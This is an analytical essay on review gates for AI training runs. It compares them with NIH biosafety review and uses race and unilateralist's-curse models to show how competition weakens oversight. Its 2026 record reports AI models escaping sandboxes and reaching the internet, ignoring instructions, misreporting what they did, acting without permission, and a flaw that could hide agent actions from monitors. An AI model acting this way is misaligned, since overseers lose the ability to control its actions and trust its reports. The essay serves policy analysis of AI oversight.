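A second layer of review covers experiments that might start a pandemic. In 2011, two groups of virologists announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Government advisers argued for months over whether journals should publish the methods, but the viruses already existed. In 2014, the government paused funding for some such experiments, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review process.

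Under the 2017 rules, NIH had to refer a proposal to its parent department, Health and Human Services, if it could *reasonably anticipate* that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen is a virus or other microbe that spreads easily and uncontrollably among people, causes severe disease, and has been made more dangerous by human alteration. A panel of federal experts weighed the risks and benefits, considered whether safer methods could answer the same question, and advised NIH on whether to fund the work. Vaccine development and the collection of natural viruses were exempt.

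The panel reviewed three projects in about five years. The public did not learn that the government had approved the first two, both on influenza, until *Science* reported it in 2019. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the government had disclosed neither the reviewers' names nor their reasoning.

A total of only three doesn't show whether the review worked. Perhaps few researchers proposed such experiments, or NIH staff didn't recognize them. If staff refer only half of the dangerous proposals, even a perfect panel will miss the other half. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in January 2023 that the department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" means, so different officials could reach different conclusions about the same proposal.

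The best-known disputed case involved bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that experiments by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not need the panel's review. As a precaution, it told EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The department's inspector general found in 2023 that NIH learned of such growth only from a late progress report, and that it had not followed up until nearly two years after the report was due. NIH says the viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic. But NIH had set a sound rule for stopping the work and then failed to check whether its condition was met. A regulator that lets a training run start, on condition that the developer stops if the model shows a given ability, could fail in the same way unless somebody tests saved copies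 of the model on a schedule.

The government issued a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for dangerous research of this type in the meantime. Researchers have had to work under a pause, a review, a revised policy and another pause in little more than a decade, which gives some support to the fear that a gate's rules will change with politics.

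### Where the comparison fails

A board that approves AI training runs needs to be right more often than a biosafety committee, because its mistakes are harder to undo. If a committee approves an experiment on an altered virus by mistake, it can often have the samples destroyed. The virus exists in a few freezers, a well-run laboratory can contain it routinely, and someone who wants it must obtain a sample or have the skill and equipment to make one. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy in hours and run on rented computers far away, so the board can't be sure of destroying every copy.

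Biologists can also list much of what worries them. They know which natural microbes cause disease, and they can measure a toxin's lethal dose in animals. The trouble over "reasonably anticipated" began when the rules moved from named organisms to a general property of something that did not yet exist. A reviewer of the biologist's layer faces that harder kind of question from the start, because nobody has a list of dangerous architectures and the same layer could serve a harmless genome model or an agent that deceives people. Existing AI laws use training compute instead of such a list, so they miss a small training run with a very good design.

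Institutions that violate the NIH Guidelines can lose public funding, which few universities can afford. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a gate for them would need its own penalties, and probably the cooperation of their chip suppliers.

A review board can check whether a successor would lack the restrictions of the AI that designed it, even without a list of dangers. If the board knows which AI proposed the design, it can compare the successor's planned data, rewards and permitted outputs with that AI's.

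## How competition weakens each gate

A laboratory that waits thirty days for a review board to approve the biologist's layer falls thirty days behind a rival that doesn't wait. Its leaders may want the review but worry about what the rival will do in that time. Two simple models describe how this can go wrong. In the first, developers take risks because they want to win. In the second, somebody trains a harmful design even though every developer wants only the common good.

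### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

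A team scores 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins with a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a laboratory with gates, a high s means putting every full-scale run through all of them, and a low s means training whatever looks promising.

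Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains s × e × ε/µ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk, which costs ε/n. Cutting safety pays as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so teams keep cutting until

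s = µ/(en),

or stay at full safety if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others.

The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams with full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2. At that µ, the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

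| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make a disaster more likely in every row, and so does more knowledge, at least for two teams. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses

s = ∆/e,

where ∆ is its lead over the second team (or full safety, once ∆ reaches e). With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, it takes so few precautions that its AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team that can't see how close its rival is has less reason to hurry.

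Both effects have exceptions. Sharing information can lower the risk. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of a disaster is 42 percent when everything is public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can lower it too. At the same enmity, with µ at 6 and each team's capability private, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

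These percentages are not forecasts, because real developers release a new model every few months instead of running one race, and they can watch one another and make agreements. But the effect of information still matters for gates, because much of what developers and evaluators now publish, such as OpenAI's losses or METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, also lets rivals judge how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues don't conclude that secrecy is best, since it can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. They suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and encouraging teams to merge.

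### Five careful developers

The second model, from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), does not require rivalry. In it, several agents can each take an action that affects all the others. Even if every agent cares only about the common good, somebody will take the action more often than is best if each relies on its own judgment, because one mistaken agent is enough. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less. The developer that trains a risky design may likewise be the one that most underestimated the risk.

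Suppose five developers each review a harmful design, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly training it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

With twenty developers, the chance that at least one trains the design is 88 percent. If they all rely on the same tests and would make the same mistake, the chance is 10 percent, but in that case all twenty train it.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that agents who allow for the curse suffer less from it, so not every group has this flaw. To bring the chance that at least one of five developers approves the harmful design back to 10 percent, each has to reduce its own chance of approving it to 2.1 percent. This stricter standard also makes each developer refuse more good designs. If reviewers' errors follow a bell curve, a developer's chance of approving a design as beneficial as that one is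 harmful falls from 90 to 70 percent. The public loses almost nothing, because at least one of the five will still approve the good design 99.8 percent of the time. But each developer now refuses three such designs in ten, and a rival will probably train them. That gives a company in a race a strong reason to reject the stricter standard, even though a group of altruists could accept it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that lone action is often valuable. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone. Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite risk, that a beneficial design is blocked. If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly vetoing such a design, at least one will block it 41 percent of the time.

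### A refusal binds only one laboratory

Both models understate the difficulty of controlling a proposed design, because they describe an action that is hard to copy. Even if a laboratory refuses to train the biologist's layer, a thief can copy the few pages that describe it, and an engineer can take the main idea to another job.

A rival can also find the same idea independently, especially if it asks a similar AI system a similar question. Suppose four other laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of finding the layer in any three months. The chance that at least one finds it is 59 percent in the first three months and 97 percent within a year. The layer then goes to new reviewers, who may not know that anyone has refused it before. Each review adds another chance that someone will approve it by mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

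The time gained is probably short. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The estimate covers performance rather than the spread of any particular design, but it suggests how quickly followers can catch up.

Refusing to train a model does keep rivals from *distilling* it (training their own model on its answers). The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones for this reason, and because there would be worse algorithms and models to steal. But refusing doesn't help with a design that has already leaked, because anyone with enough chips can train it.

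Laboratories could tell one another which designs they have refused. The warning would have to explain the danger without giving away the method, for instance by saying that a certain kind of memory component makes a model's reasoning unreadable to monitors. Reviewers at other laboratories could then look for the same property in designs from different AI systems. Antitrust law is part of the obstacle, because it limits what competitors may agree on. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in September to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body might be able to pass on these warnings.

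### The pressure on each gate

A strict limit on training compute gives engineers a reason to ask a restricted system for the kind of layer the biologist wanted, because an efficient design can stay under the limit. Companies also have a financial reason to approve requests for chips. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, Yeni Şafak reports, and must pay whether or not it trains anything. It can use idle chips to serve customers, but another team will always be asking for them to start a training run.

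Reviews can become shorter without anyone canceling them. A laboratory might allow 48 hours for objections and then treat silence as approval, or have an AI read the code and send people only the parts it marks as unusual. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that new models could arrive so quickly that the company may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. It would then have to choose, as in the race model, between waiting for the review and getting ahead.

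Monitoring also uses computing power. After its summer incidents, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20 percent as much compute as the models themselves use, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to run those models about 17 percent less to make room for the monitoring. A rival that doesn't monitor can use that compute for training.

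A company can weaken its safety policy by rewriting it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each level of its policy before training a model at the level below. It had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said it had defined the capability thresholds for the next level, but the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had originally promised.

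In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This rule resembles the equation s = ∆/e, where precautions depend on the lead. A company could defend it by arguing that if it pauses while an equally capable but less careful rival continues, the rival will build the same dangerous model. But every company in a close race can make that argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

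Many proposals for slower development similarly depend on rivals. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever others did. Two further steps, limits on the rate of progress and agreements with authoritarian countries, require other companies or governments to take part. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to let others watch it, not to slow down. An earlier Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches said the company would never have to keep it.

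A conditional promise has some value. Suppose two companies each promise not to start a training run unless the other does. If they trust each other, neither trains, but if they suspect each other, both do. Either way, both keep their promises. The result depends on what each can verify. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step because they could confirm that a rival really has stopped.

Competition can also weaken outside approval. The AI Futures Project would relax its proposed limit on each company's risk if China accelerated. It also expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe. Companies have already softened a weaker requirement. An early version of California's SB 53 would have made developers' reports on internal risks public. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, lawmakers dropped this after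 fierce opposition from companies, which can now file the reports privately.

### When one cause weakens every gate

A laboratory with several gates might seem safe even if each is unreliable. Suppose a harmful design has to get past the people who allocate chips, a technical reviewer, the company's safety committee and an outside board, and each wrongly lets through 20 percent of harmful designs. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a design gets past all four is

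0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or one in 625.

But competition can affect all four at once. Say that four-fifths of harmful designs arrive in quiet periods, when each gate lets through 10 percent. The rest arrive when a rival is about to release a better model, and each gate then lets through 60 percent. The average failure rate is still 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20 percent. The chance that a design gets past all four is now

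0.8 × 0.1⁴ + 0.2 × 0.6⁴ = 0.026,

or about one in 38, sixteen times what simple multiplication gives. Nearly all of these failures happen in the hurried periods.

Auditing each gate separately would give the same 20 percent in both cases. The laboratory has to record when failures happen, especially whether several gates fail in the same weeks. It could also compare approvals from the month before a rival's expected release with those from quieter months.

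The value of a fifth gate therefore depends on whether it weakens along with the others. If it does, adding it lowers the combined failure rate from 2.6 to 1.6 percent. A gate with the same average failure rate that fails 20 percent of the time in both quiet and hurried periods lowers it to 0.5 percent. A laboratory should therefore look for a gate that rivals' releases don't affect, even if it is no better on an ordinary day.

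OpenAI's September guidelines for training call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't concentrated at one level of management. Three executives responsible for the same launch may all yield to competitive pressure. Engineers and board members have other concerns, but if most of them own shares in the company, they too lose money when a rival succeeds.

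Governments also race, even though a government agency doesn't lose customers when a rival releases a model. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A national licensing board could therefore become a weaker check at the same time as the companies it supervises, if both believe that a rival country is about to pull ahead.

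### What developers stopped in 2026

All the pauses of 2026 involved general-purpose models, and the developer itself decided on each.

| When | Developer | What stopped | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Nothing; it dropped its promise to pause | | None at the time |
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
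| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Research time and extra compute for monitoring |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Research time |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled | One product; the base model remains |
| November | Anthropic | Start of the next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Part of its lead; over 100 staff moved to safety work |

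OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company continued training and testing on a smaller scale to study models' behavior and check new safeguards, so the pause would not have prevented proxy runs of a new design. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on August 28.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that agents could escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after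 security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

Eleven days was enough to find and repair serious faults. It is harder to say whether it was enough to find most of them, because OpenAI chose the tests and decided when the results were good enough.

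Rivals kept releasing models during these months. According to 9to5Mac and 9to5Google, xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. No rival visibly waited for OpenAI, but these companies had probably finished most of the work before the pauses began, so the dates don't prove that anyone took advantage of them.

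Anthropic disclosed in its October filing for a stock market listing that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect its models from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In November, Amodei presented the same delay, by then at least six weeks, as a step toward pacing the frontier.

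Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, set up highly restricted computing clusters and improve its training data. It also began assessing significant algorithmic advances before including them in a training run, to check whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the resulting models. Of everything developers announced in 2026, this assessment comes closest to a gate for proposed designs. A laboratory that followed it would have to examine the biologist's layer whether a person or an AI had proposed it. Anthropic alone decides which advances are significant and what happens when one fails the assessment.

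The delay did not interrupt Anthropic's sales. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and listed its shares ten days later. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it published the essay, which suggests that investors did not expect the six-week delay to cost the company much, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

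### A stopped run and a withheld model

The decisions to withhold Mythos and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra came after training, so neither was a gate before it. Stopping a training run leaves no new model to steal, misuse or set to work on a successor, but all three remain possible when a laboratory withholds a finished model. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos in April, on the same day that Anthropic announced the model and declared it too dangerous for the public.

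A company in a race also gives up only part of a model's value by withholding it, because it loses sales but its researchers can keep using the model. thezvi reports, quoting The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and build later versions of GPT-6 from it, so the cancellation did not stop the design behind the product. Chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

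A company gives up more when it withdraws a model from internal use. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI took down an unreleased model that had ignored instructions, found a way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results publicly. Transformer reports that no law required the withdrawal, and that an OpenAI employee said it slowed the company's own research. OpenAI improved its safeguards and resumed using the model. It disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

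### Before an incident and after one

OpenAI's pauses in August and September came after its agents had escaped. A visible failure makes a pause easier to approve because executives can explain the pause to investors and staff, and rivals may expect similar trouble. It also gives engineers a specific problem to fix. Anthropic's November delay is the exception among the stopped runs in the table because, by Amodei's account in The Straits Times, no incident prompted it. But Anthropic had seen its own models break into outside systems during tests earlier in the year.

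A restricted designer's proposal does nothing until somebody trains it, so waiting for an incident before acting means waiting too long. The executives who decide on the full-scale run will have no failure to cite as a reason for delay, but they will know exactly what a delay would cost. At Anthropic, more than 80 percent of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. If a model would have six months on the market before a rival's release on a fixed date, a six-week delay removes nearly a quarter of that time.

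### Who can afford to wait

Amodei argues that competition can also strengthen precautions, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei admits a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, and a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence by doing so itself, and that it could set an example from second place.

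The record of 2026 shows that a developer can stop for days or weeks and survive, but not that one would stop for a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow the frontier by itself, and that its core plan was to have AI build better AI, without which it expected to lose to rivals. The six-week delay in the same filing is evidence against the strongest version of that reading, since Anthropic chose it alone, though six weeks is a small concession for a company whose plan depends on going faster.

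One objection to examples of restraint is that restraint is easiest for the developer in the lead. Thezvi made this point in September, when the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic ahead. He suggested that Anthropic use its lead to hold back new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November.

OpenAI's September pause doesn't fit this reply as well, because the company stopped while its closest rival was moving ahead. So a lead isn't strictly necessary for a pause. But that pause lasted eleven days and followed a public failure, and users might have disliked the model OpenAI canceled. A lead probably matters more for a long pause before anything has gone wrong.

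Slowing down also shrinks the lead that allows a company to slow down. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rival did not slow down, a six-week delay would cut that lead nearly in half. A second would leave Anthropic about a week ahead, and its February policy would then not require it to pause, however poor its safeguards were.
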